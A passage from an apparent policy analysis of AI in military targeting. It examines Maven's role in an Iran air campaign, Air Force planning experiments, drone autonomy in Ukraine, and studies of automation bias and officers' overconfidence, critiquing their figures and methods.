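CSIS calls the Iranian figure a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It is nearly seven times the 1991 figure but only about twice the 2003 figure, and Maven did not exist in 2003. "Tenfold" probably describes how many targets the staff can process, since Rudaw cites a rise from fewer than 100 a day before the Pentagon added AI.

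Better bombs explain much of the earlier growth. *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) quotes a US government audit which found that in 1991 coalition aircraft delivered an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target they destroyed. On the opening night in 2003, coalition aircraft used only guided weapons.

Over a whole month, the Iran campaign looks less exceptional. US forces struck more than 11,000 targets in 29 days, or about 380 a day, according to U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The Air Force counted 19,898 aim points in 30 days in Iraq in 2003, or about 660 a day. The units differ, and nearly four-fifths of the 2003 aim points came from support for ground troops and attacks on Iraqi forces in the field. But Central Command's targets include single launchers and radars as well as whole installations,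 according to Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*, so some may be little bigger than an aim point. RUSI describes the tempo in Iran as unachievable by humans alone. The 2003 record makes that doubtful, at least if RUSI means the number of strikes rather than the number of people needed to prepare them.

### What else set the pace in Iran

The rate of strikes fell after the first day. According to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, Central Command counted more than 1,250 targets after 48 hours, which implies about 250 on the second day. Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reported that the total passed 5,000 in the first ten days. That is roughly 470 a day from day three to day ten, followed by roughly 320 a day until day 29. These daily rates are approximate because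 all the totals are round minimums.

Maven was no slower on the second day, so the higher number of strikes on the first day is more likely due to the long list of targets US forces had prepared in advance and the aircraft and missiles they had massed to strike them. Caine said the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets and 30 days of moving forces into the region.

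The same thing happened in 2003. American staff had spent months compiling files on Iraqi targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* (2003). Garamone (2003) reported in *Coalition aircraft flew more than 1,500 sorties over Iraq* that by 24 March, only 200 of more than 800 strike sorties went to preplanned targets. The rest went to targets that had emerged during the fighting.

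AI may have helped to prepare the Iranian target list, and if Sankar is even roughly right, it saved a great deal of work. But it would have saved that work in the weeks or months before the war, and the first day's total mostly reflects how many weapons the United States could deliver at once. Maven's speed should matter more later, when staff have to find new targets and strike them before they move. Central Command's totals combine targets prepared before the war with those found during it.

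Aircraft still limit how many targets a force can strike, however long its target list, because choosing targets faster doesn't help a bomber return to base and rearm any sooner. Central Command reported more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, about one for each target. In 2003, coalition fighters and bombers flew about 20,700 sorties and struck about 19,900 aim points, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives. The similar ratios may be a coincidence, since ships and ground launchers also fired on Iran and the two counts use different units.

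Political choices also changed the pace. At the briefing with Caine, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised "maximum authorities" and "No stupid rules of engagement". If commanders needed fewer permissions, strikes would have come faster with any software. Nobody fought the same campaign under the same rules without AI, so the effects of AI and looser rules cannot be separated using the strike count. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, says US forces are using it in combat on an unprecedented scale. But in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she also says the first day's thousand targets were not necessarily due to AI.

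Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, described a fairly modest role for AI. He told Manson that the tools initially screened data and suggested points of interest, and that people verified these and selected the targets. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, other officials described a larger role, saying that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons.

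Accounts conflict on what Claude did inside Maven. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an interface that helps other programs work together and does not recommend targets. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If Military Times is right, AI was doing some of the lawyers' work in the targeting cycle, which would be a bigger change than screening images faster.

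### Minutes per target

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and can now process 5,000, according to Manson's reporting as summarised by GZERO Media (2026). Manson thinks the ability to cross-check targets is eroding as the process speeds up.

Suppose a headquarters has 20 review posts and staffs every one of them around the clock:

20 posts × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 28,800 minutes of review a day

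At 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 28.8 minutes. At 5,000, each gets 5.8 minutes.

This assumption is generous, because keeping 20 posts staffed around the clock takes at least 60 people on eight-hour shifts, even if they take no breaks and have no other duties. If the whole cell has 20 people and each works 12 hours, the figures fall to 14.4 and 2.9 minutes. Requiring two people to check every target separately would halve them again.

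The earlier warehouse example assumed that a real check takes at least 15 minutes. At that rate, the 20 posts could review at most 1,920 targets a day, and reviewing 5,000 a day would take at least 53 posts. The extra posts would cost very little compared with a month of bombing, so an army that keeps only 20 does so by choice.

The calculation can also overstate the time pressure. The 5,000 figure is the number of targets the system can process in a day, and US forces have never reported striking anything close to that many. At the campaign's average of 380 a day, staff in the 20 posts would have about 76 minutes per target, although they would also have to spend time on targets they rejected. They could also have reviewed much of the opening day's list long before the war, but an early review can go out of date if a building later changes use, as the school in Minab had.

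How much checking a target needs depends on how often the software is wrong. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated in 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no new accuracy rate.

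Even a very accurate system makes more mistakes when it produces more targets. At 98% accuracy, 1,000 targets a day would include about 20 mistakes, and 5,000 would include about 100. The same reviewers would have five times as many mistakes to catch and a fifth of the time to check each target.

### Plans written in seconds

The US Air Force compared people and software more directly in 2025, in three experiments called DASH. Software makers and military staff worked on the same planning problems, and each group had to produce courses of action, which are plans for using the available aircraft, weapons and other forces.

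In the second experiment, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the mistakes were subtle, such as failing to account for which sensor suited particular weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools.

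Someone has to find those mistakes. Staff who check all ten plans will finish before colleagues writing three by hand only if each check takes less than about a minute and a half. Staff could instead stop at the first sound plan, but then they would get little benefit from the others.

The software did much better in the third experiment, DASH-3. It produced recommendations up to 90% faster than people did, and evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. The staff took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. These figures come from an official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

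The Air Force itself scored the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), so the service that wanted the tools was also judging them. Neither account states how many plans the evaluators scored or whether they knew which ones came from software. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the staff as a whole. It would have been fairer to use the average tool's score or the best human team's score.

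Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, had many doubts too. He had deliberately given the staff problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best tool had tidied the same material beforehand so that its software could use it.

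Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for making an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, making one ten times faster would shorten the whole process by about 7%.

The organisers of DASH-3 added weather by hand, by announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was delayed. The 97% score is therefore poor evidence that the tools had overcome the weakness General Claude described in the second experiment.

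Even so, the staff's 48% should worry an air force. In war, hurried people face unfamiliar problems, and software that retains every figure in the briefing could help them a good deal, even if it would not beat experienced planners at familiar work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point. Used this way, the software helps the same people plan faster, as the acceleration thesis predicts, provided they have time to complete the solutions.

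### Drones and software in Ukraine

Ukraine has used AI over a much longer period of fighting and against an enemy that adapts. Its forces use the Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems to combine battlefield reports and recommend actions, according to Kahn and colleagues. The time these systems save is hard to estimate because Ukraine has no comparable front where its forces fight without them.

Autonomy has made more visible progress in drones. By early 2025 Ukraine had begun using the Bumblebee, a drone whose software can carry out the last part of an attack by itself. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that it had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by that spring and has flown thousands since. That is still a small number for this war, since Britain alone delivered 100,000 drones to Ukraine in 2025. The software also did not necessarily carry out the attack on every mission.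 If an operator chose a tank and the drone then steered itself into it, the Pentagon would call the weapon semi-autonomous.

Russia's best-known equivalent is the Lancet, a drone that circles until it dives on a target. Open-source trackers had recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, and Russia claimed that nearly 78% hit. Ruzic writes that Russian software selects targets without meaningful human review. However, his example from January 2026 is more conventional. Reconnaissance drones sent the coordinates of an anti-aircraft gun, and a Lancet then destroyed it.

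Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of all targets, because the enemy camouflages them. The admission is fairly credible because it could hurt his sales. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator, and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times said the same. Companies have an obvious reason to say so, and their statements don't show what units do at the front. But Matviyuk wants to reduce the operator's role, and he thinks autonomy works well in large offensives, where targets are in the open.

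On this evidence, software had taken over a good deal of the steering of drones in Ukraine by 2026, but much less of the targeting. Camouflage limited autonomous targeting at least as much as any rule did, so autonomy could spread quickly if the software could detect camouflaged targets.

### Targets struck and wars won

A count of targets also does not show whether hitting them achieved anything. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, argues that the Iran campaign showed operational skill but lacked a causal mechanism linking the targets to the war's aims. Faster software does not supply that link, because staff can strike a list of missile sites in a day without knowing how the enemy's government will respond.

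The 2003 campaign in Iraq shows that a fast, large air campaign may not achieve a war's political aims. Coalition aircraft struck nearly 20,000 aim points, and Baghdad fell on 9 April, less than three weeks after the main air attack began. The Air Force's tally of the campaign also lists the war's first political objective, a stable Iraq with its territory intact, but American troops were still fighting there years later.

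## Experiments on whether soldiers follow AI advice

Experiments can give some evidence of how closely people examine targets, which a count of strikes cannot do. Researchers know when the advice is wrong and can record what people decide after seeing it. Since 2022, they have tested American cadets, Australian trainee officers and more than 2,000 Israeli military personnel. Overall, participants relied on AI less than critics of military AI would expect, and the Israelis were more willing to approve a strike when a human officer had proposed it than when an AI system had. But each cadet or trainee made only a few decisions, and no real strike depended on any of them.

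### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. A guide showed which wings, wing tips and tails to look for.

After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. Once they had answered, most received a message from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message gave the teammate's identification, which was right or wrong at random, and said whether the teammate had completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

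Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With two possible answers and random advice, the teammate should have disagreed with them in only about half the rounds. If hardly anyone switched when the teammate agreed, participants gave way in nearly half of the disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who know nothing about AI may fear it, those who know a little may overestimate their understanding (the Dunning-Kruger effect), and experts should know its faults. The survey measured participants' background in AI with two quiz questions and others about programming, the apps they used and what they had heard about AI. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most.

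Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most prone to automation bias. But they interpret the novices' 20% as a sign of aversion and the experts' 16% as balanced reliance, even though the experts took less advice. Their main measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it cannot show who relied on AI too much. A separate analysis does suggest that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly when practising, about half of the switches it counted were improvements for those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. But the survey had few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both quiz questions.

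Another problem is that participants did little better than chance at the task, averaging 53% in the practice rounds when guessing would have given them 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a teammate with extensive training, so many of the switches that turned out badly may have been sensible. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

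### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where a participant could check the advice against the picture. In the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden, so following wrong advice might have been reasonable.

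The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians did. The paper gives two sets of rates, 3.9% for cadets against 9.0% for civilians and 8.3% against 18.2%, which appear to have different denominators. The first set seems to count every easy round with AI advice, right or wrong. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of all rounds, there should be about 519 such rounds, close to the 516 the paper reports. The second set covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Halving the number of rounds in the first set, because the advice was wrong about half the time, gives almost the same rates as the model.

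| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong answer after AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, if half were wrong | About 8% | About 18% |
| Model's estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second set is the better guide to what happens when the software makes a mistake, but it is imprecise for the cadets because they made only 20 such errors. The model's 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

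Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The study did not assign some cadets to receive the training and others to go without it. The cadets also started out better at the task, averaging 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, and took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and AI background, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. However, the model may have missed the effect of AI background because it was designed to detect a steady rise or fall, and the earlier survey had found a curve.

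Attention could also explain part of the difference. Someone who clicks at random will often switch to a wrong answer, which looks the same as automation bias in this experiment. The civilians' near-chance practice scores suggest that some of them were not trying hard. The cadets had volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit and may have cared more about identifying aircraft.

The cadets also paid more attention to what the message said about the teammate's training. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the teammate had extensive testing and training and in 4.6% when it did not. The civilians switched at almost the same rate (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the teammate was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. Overall switching rates are higher in the paper's summary statistics, at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but the cadets still switched much less.

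Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was sensible given what the cadets knew. But the supposedly well-tested teammate was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to a worthless claim about quality. Officers could be in the same position if a system does well in tests and is then used in different conditions. Maven, for example, did much worse in bad weather, so a true statement about its tests in sunshine could mislead an officer working under cloud.

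### Agreement counted as rejection

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. On these figures, algorithm aversion was about eleven times as common as automation bias among the cadets, but the 44.4% almost certainly includes trials in which cadets had agreed with the AI from the start.

Kahn and colleagues count participants as following advice only if they change their answer to match it. A cadet who answered "enemy", saw that the AI also said "enemy" and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. According to the paper, the analysis used rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but that should have left about 258 rounds for the cadets. The 516 rounds reported are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

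The cadets' skill also casts doubt on the count of 229 rejections of correct advice. If the AI was right in about 258 of the 516 rounds, the cadets would have rejected its advice in 89% of those rounds. A person can reject correct advice only after giving a wrong answer, so the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in at least 89% of those rounds. In practice they were wrong only 23% of the time.

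A more realistic rate comes from assuming that the cadets did as well in the easy rounds as in practice. They would then have disagreed with correct advice about 59 times, switching to the AI's answer about 29 times and keeping their wrong answer about 30 times. These real rejections would make up about 6% of all the easy rounds with AI advice, or half of the cases in which the AI could have corrected a mistake. The estimate is rough because cadets may have done worse under time pressure. It still suggests that aversion was far less than eleven times as common as automation bias, although rejecting half of the useful corrections would be a real problem.

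Counting changed answers also hides another kind of mistake. When a cadet began with a wrong answer and the AI gave the same wrong answer, keeping it appears to count as correctly rejecting bad advice. This could be the more dangerous case in a headquarters. An analyst who already suspects that a warehouse holds rockets may stop looking once the software's output matches that suspicion.

### Strikes that software proposes

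The aircraft task involves no decision to kill anyone. The two experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, are much closer to real targeting. Shereshevsky ran them with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. They built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve a proposed strike after receiving information about it from either the software or human intelligence officers.

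The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, suggests that people might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human judgment because they worry about AI's limitations and gaps in accountability.

Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reprints the abstract, which describes this as strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the gap, so it is unclear whether the difference is large enough to affect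 which strikes go ahead in practice.

The result is still important, because many legal scholars have assumed that officers will defer to AI. But comparing how participants responded to software and to people cannot show whether they approved too many strikes. Suppose only 40 of 100 proposed strikes should be approved. If officers approve 70 when people propose them and 60 when software does, they are warier of the software but still approve at least 20 strikes they should have refused. Some of the extra refusals when software proposed the strike may also have been good decisions rather than algorithm aversion.

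The participants' greater caution about strikes with high expected civilian harm is encouraging, but it depends on the officer knowing about the harm. If the software has missed a clinic, its estimate of the harm will be too low, and the officer will have less reason to hesitate when hesitation would help most.

The gap between software and human officers disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract describes this as adding features of "explainable AI", which shows some of the reasons or evidence behind its output. The researchers think the added detail led people to consider the recommendations more carefully. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the screens in the second experiment showed three pieces of source data for each strike.

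If that is right, the explanation partly served as more evidence about the target, and people may have stopped caring where a recommendation came from because they could judge the evidence themselves, which would be good. But an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive, particularly if the source data are out of date. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, and that designs work better when they push people to check the output independently. To find out which effect the Israeli screens had, the researchers would need to show explanations for both sound and unsound strikes. A good explanation should lead officers to approve more sound strikes and fewer unsound ones.

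### A gunner and a robot adviser

Australian researchers found an even weaker response to AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some strangers carried a rifle or another gun, and others a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software produces, either correct or incorrect, and others had no labels.

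Neither having the labels nor how accurate they were made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes. The researchers had also warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

The labels could not have helped much in one of the two sets of clips, because the trainees were already deciding correctly about 95% of the time. In the other set, the researchers' estimates for the sharper footage imply that trainees shot about 93% of the strangers carrying rifles but also about 71% of those carrying cameras, if the researchers used the standard statistical model for choices of this kind. Good labels could have helped a lot there, but the trainees seem to have got little from them.

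But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. For that same footage, the best estimate is that correct labels had no effect compared with the average clip, but within the margin of error they could have raised the odds of a correct decision by about half or cut them by about a third. With a warning and a clear view of the scene, these trainees did not rely on the software heavily enough for an experiment of this size to detect, but this does not show that soldiers ignore such software.

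American cadets paid considerably more attention to advice in a field study with a robot. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

At the end, each cadet answered a question about an imaginary war that made them weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill about six million people in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill about four million. After their first answer, the cadets received written advice from their assistant to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. They answered again, received the opposite advice, to minimise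 civilian deaths, and answered a third time.

The first piece of advice changed the answers of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human, or just under half of each group. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their answers again after the second piece of advice, and 16 returned to their original answers.

The groups were too small to establish that the robot and the human had similar influence, since a real difference of 25 percentage points in either direction would be compatible with the result. No group of cadets answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have happened because the researchers kept asking. Since the dilemma has no agreed correct answer, the experiment can show that the robot influenced the cadets but not that they relied on it too much.

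The Australians probably ignored the labels, while many of the American cadets followed the robot, partly because the Australians could look at the stranger. The cadets had no picture to check, only a hard question and somebody's opinion about it. Officers in a targeting cell are often in between. They can look at a satellite image, but they may have to rely on the same software to choose the image, mark the building and summarise the intercepted calls. The Australian result is less reassuring when officers can check less independently.

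### What the laboratory leaves out

None of these experiments tests how soldiers treat a targeting system that has been right for weeks. In the aircraft task the advice was wrong half the time, and a cadet received AI advice in only about two of the easy rounds, which is hardly enough to form a habit. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. This suggests that a cadet who resisted an unreliable system over a few rounds might check a reliable one less carefully after a month. A better system would still make fewer mistakes, so wrong strikes could fall even if officers caught a smaller share of its mistakes.

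The aircraft task also made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice, much as Talbert recommends for targeting. An officer who opens a folder with a proposed target already on the cover has not committed to an answer first. The cadets' low error rate may therefore partly reflect a safeguard that real headquarters often lack. The task did not measure errors of omission either, because participants never had to notice something the AI had not mentioned.

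A seven-second limit creates some time pressure, but ten rounds are a poor substitute for the tenth hour of a shift with 200 folders still to clear. People in the nine-country survey switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds always came last, so boredom or tiredness could also explain the increase.

Orders could matter even more than fatigue. An officer may distrust a system but approve its targets anyway because a commander has set a quota or told the staff to accept its output. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with an individual's automation bias. Such pressure could help reconcile the Israeli experiments, in which participants were free to refuse, with reports from Gaza, cited in Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits*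 (2026), that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. Refusing a strike in an experiment also has no consequences, whereas in war it might let a rocket crew escape or annoy a superior.

Some of the findings should still apply in war. Officers will probably respond to what they hear about a system's testing, because they usually know little else about it. They will probably also be more careful about a strike when they expect it to kill many civilians, if they have time. Officers who see the underlying evidence should be less influenced by the source of a recommendation, but this is an improvement only if the evidence is good.

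The error rates are much less likely to carry over. The 8.3% comes from a survey of about 12 minutes in which mostly 22- and 23-year-olds identified aircraft, and it would be a mistake to use it to predict how many false targets a Maven user will approve. The Israeli finding that people preferred human advice to AI advice is better evidence about soldiers' attitudes, since it comes from a large military sample and a realistic system. But it does not show what the same soldiers would do late at night, with a quota to meet and a system that had made no obvious mistakes since they started using it.

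Testing whether people catch rare errors would be expensive in a laboratory. If a system is right 98% of the time, a participant has to review 1,000 cases to see 20 wrong ones. At three minutes each, that takes 50 hours, which helps to explain why researchers make the advice wrong half the time. The armed forces could run the test more cheaply, because their staff already spend days reviewing practice targets in exercises such as Scarlet Dragon. The organisers could plant a few false targets, put evidence against each one in its folder, and set a quota for only half the teams. They could then count the false targets each team approved and see whether the teams got worse during the week.

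## How well officers judge their own certainty

The experiments on cadets and Israeli personnel recorded whether people followed advice, but showed little about how sure they were of their decisions. An officer who is certain that a warehouse holds rockets is unlikely to ask for another photograph, whether or not AI suggested the idea. The best evidence on how certain officials tend to be comes from surveys that did not involve AI.

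### Officials without software

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 countries. The officials were attending military colleges in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2015 and 2023, and nearly three-quarters were serving in the armed forces. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

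The officials were overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of percentages, since statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

Friedman compares the officials with 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament.

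| Stated chance | True for officials | True for the public | True for tournament forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The forecasters answered different questions and could research them, so the comparison with the officials somewhat favors the forecasters. The comparison with the public is fairer, and it suggests that a career in national security had done little to improve the officials' calibration.

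The officials did know something. Statements they thought likely were true more often than statements they thought unlikely, but they claimed so much certainty that they threw the advantage away. Friedman shows this with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over all judgments. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. If an official says 90% about 100 statements and 57 are true, the score is:

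(57 × 0.1² + 43 × 0.9²) / 100 ≈ 0.354

An official who answered 57% to every question would have scored about 0.245, where lower is better. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked to judge. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs they came to 110%. This matters for targeting because officers are also asked to confirm a statement, such as that a building is a rocket store. They may give that statement a higher probability than if they had to divide 100% between a rocket store, a furniture store and an empty building. Friedman recommends dividing the probability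 between alternatives in this way, and cites the American analysts who concluded in 2002 that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, when it was using them for conventional rockets.

A little training helped. Randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have done better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not read this. But 0.274 is still worse than the score from answering 50% every time, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond the survey. About 91% of the improvement came from officials being less certain in general, not from getting better at telling true statements from false ones, so in a targeting cell that kind of caution would delay good strikes as well as bad ones.

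The 33-point figure should not be applied directly to targeting. The officials in Friedman's survey answered quickly, without a folder of evidence, and overconfidence looks worse when questions are hard or have surprising answers. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made in their real work. Those forecasts were underconfident. Procedures and colleagues may therefore correct individual overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. But an officer with three minutes for each target has little time to follow procedures or consult colleagues, and is probably more like the officials Friedman surveyed than the Canadian analysts.

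### What officers say they trust

Surveys of officers' trust in AI do not measure how well officers judge their own certainty. The most detailed is by Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College. His *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment he ran in October 2023 with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges.

In a conjoint experiment, people rate several invented descriptions, each with many features that the researcher varies at random. One officer might read about a highly precise, fully autonomous system that kills few civilians, and then about a less precise one under human control. Because the other features also vary at random, their effects roughly cancel out when the researcher compares all the highly precise systems with all the less precise ones. A small sample can therefore yield estimates for many features. Lushenko's earlier summary of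 the survey, *Trust but verify* (2024), reports nearly 100 usable responses and over 800 ratings.

The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko varied nine features: the platform, the purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, American soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

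| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

It made no clear difference whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or France had it too.

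Lushenko's averages suggest that the officers in his study trusted AI moderately, under conditions most people would consider sensible, though he concludes that they are sceptical of it. Even fully autonomous systems scored 0.59, above the midpoint of the scale. Among the averages he reports, only the one for systems with the most civilian deaths fell below the midpoint, at 0.47.

The survey is also a weak guide to decision-support systems. The 2026 article presents it as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario describes a new technology in combat, and Lushenko's 2024 summary treats it as a survey about the battlefield. More importantly, the descriptions gave officers the facts they needed to judge a system, whereas a Maven user does not know in advance how many civilians Maven's mistakes will kill. The survey shows what would make officers trust a system, but not whether they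 could tell if a real one deserved that trust.

Nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes took the same survey a month later. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission.

Another of Lushenko's experiments gives a stronger reason for caution about trust surveys. For *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), he asked officers at the same two colleges whether they trusted an AI system and whether they supported its use. Those who read about AI making tactical decisions under machine oversight supported its use more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that their services have already chosen.

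If he is right, officers who report little trust in the software when surveyed may still not check its output. People may also be poor judges of how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used it for simple tasks significantly more often than people predicted, with no sign that it saved them time or effort. Officers asked in a survey how often they rely on the software could therefore underestimate their use.

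### Whether AI help makes people too sure

The experiments on whether AI makes people overrate their own performance have all used civilians. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of this research, they scored about three points higher than a reference group but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

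People often overrate their own performance without AI, so a study in which everyone used it cannot show that AI caused the overrating. The team later ran experiments with about 500 people, half of them without AI, and promised participants extra pay for accurate self-assessment, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. They concluded that AI use leads people to overestimate how well they did.

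*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a larger study, found no such effect. Its 704 participants predicted their scores on a final test, and on average every group predicted too low. People without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 of a question and people with ordinary AI help by 0.53, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. People's confidence also distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well in each group. The effect of AI on self-assessment probably depends on the task and on when people make the estimate.

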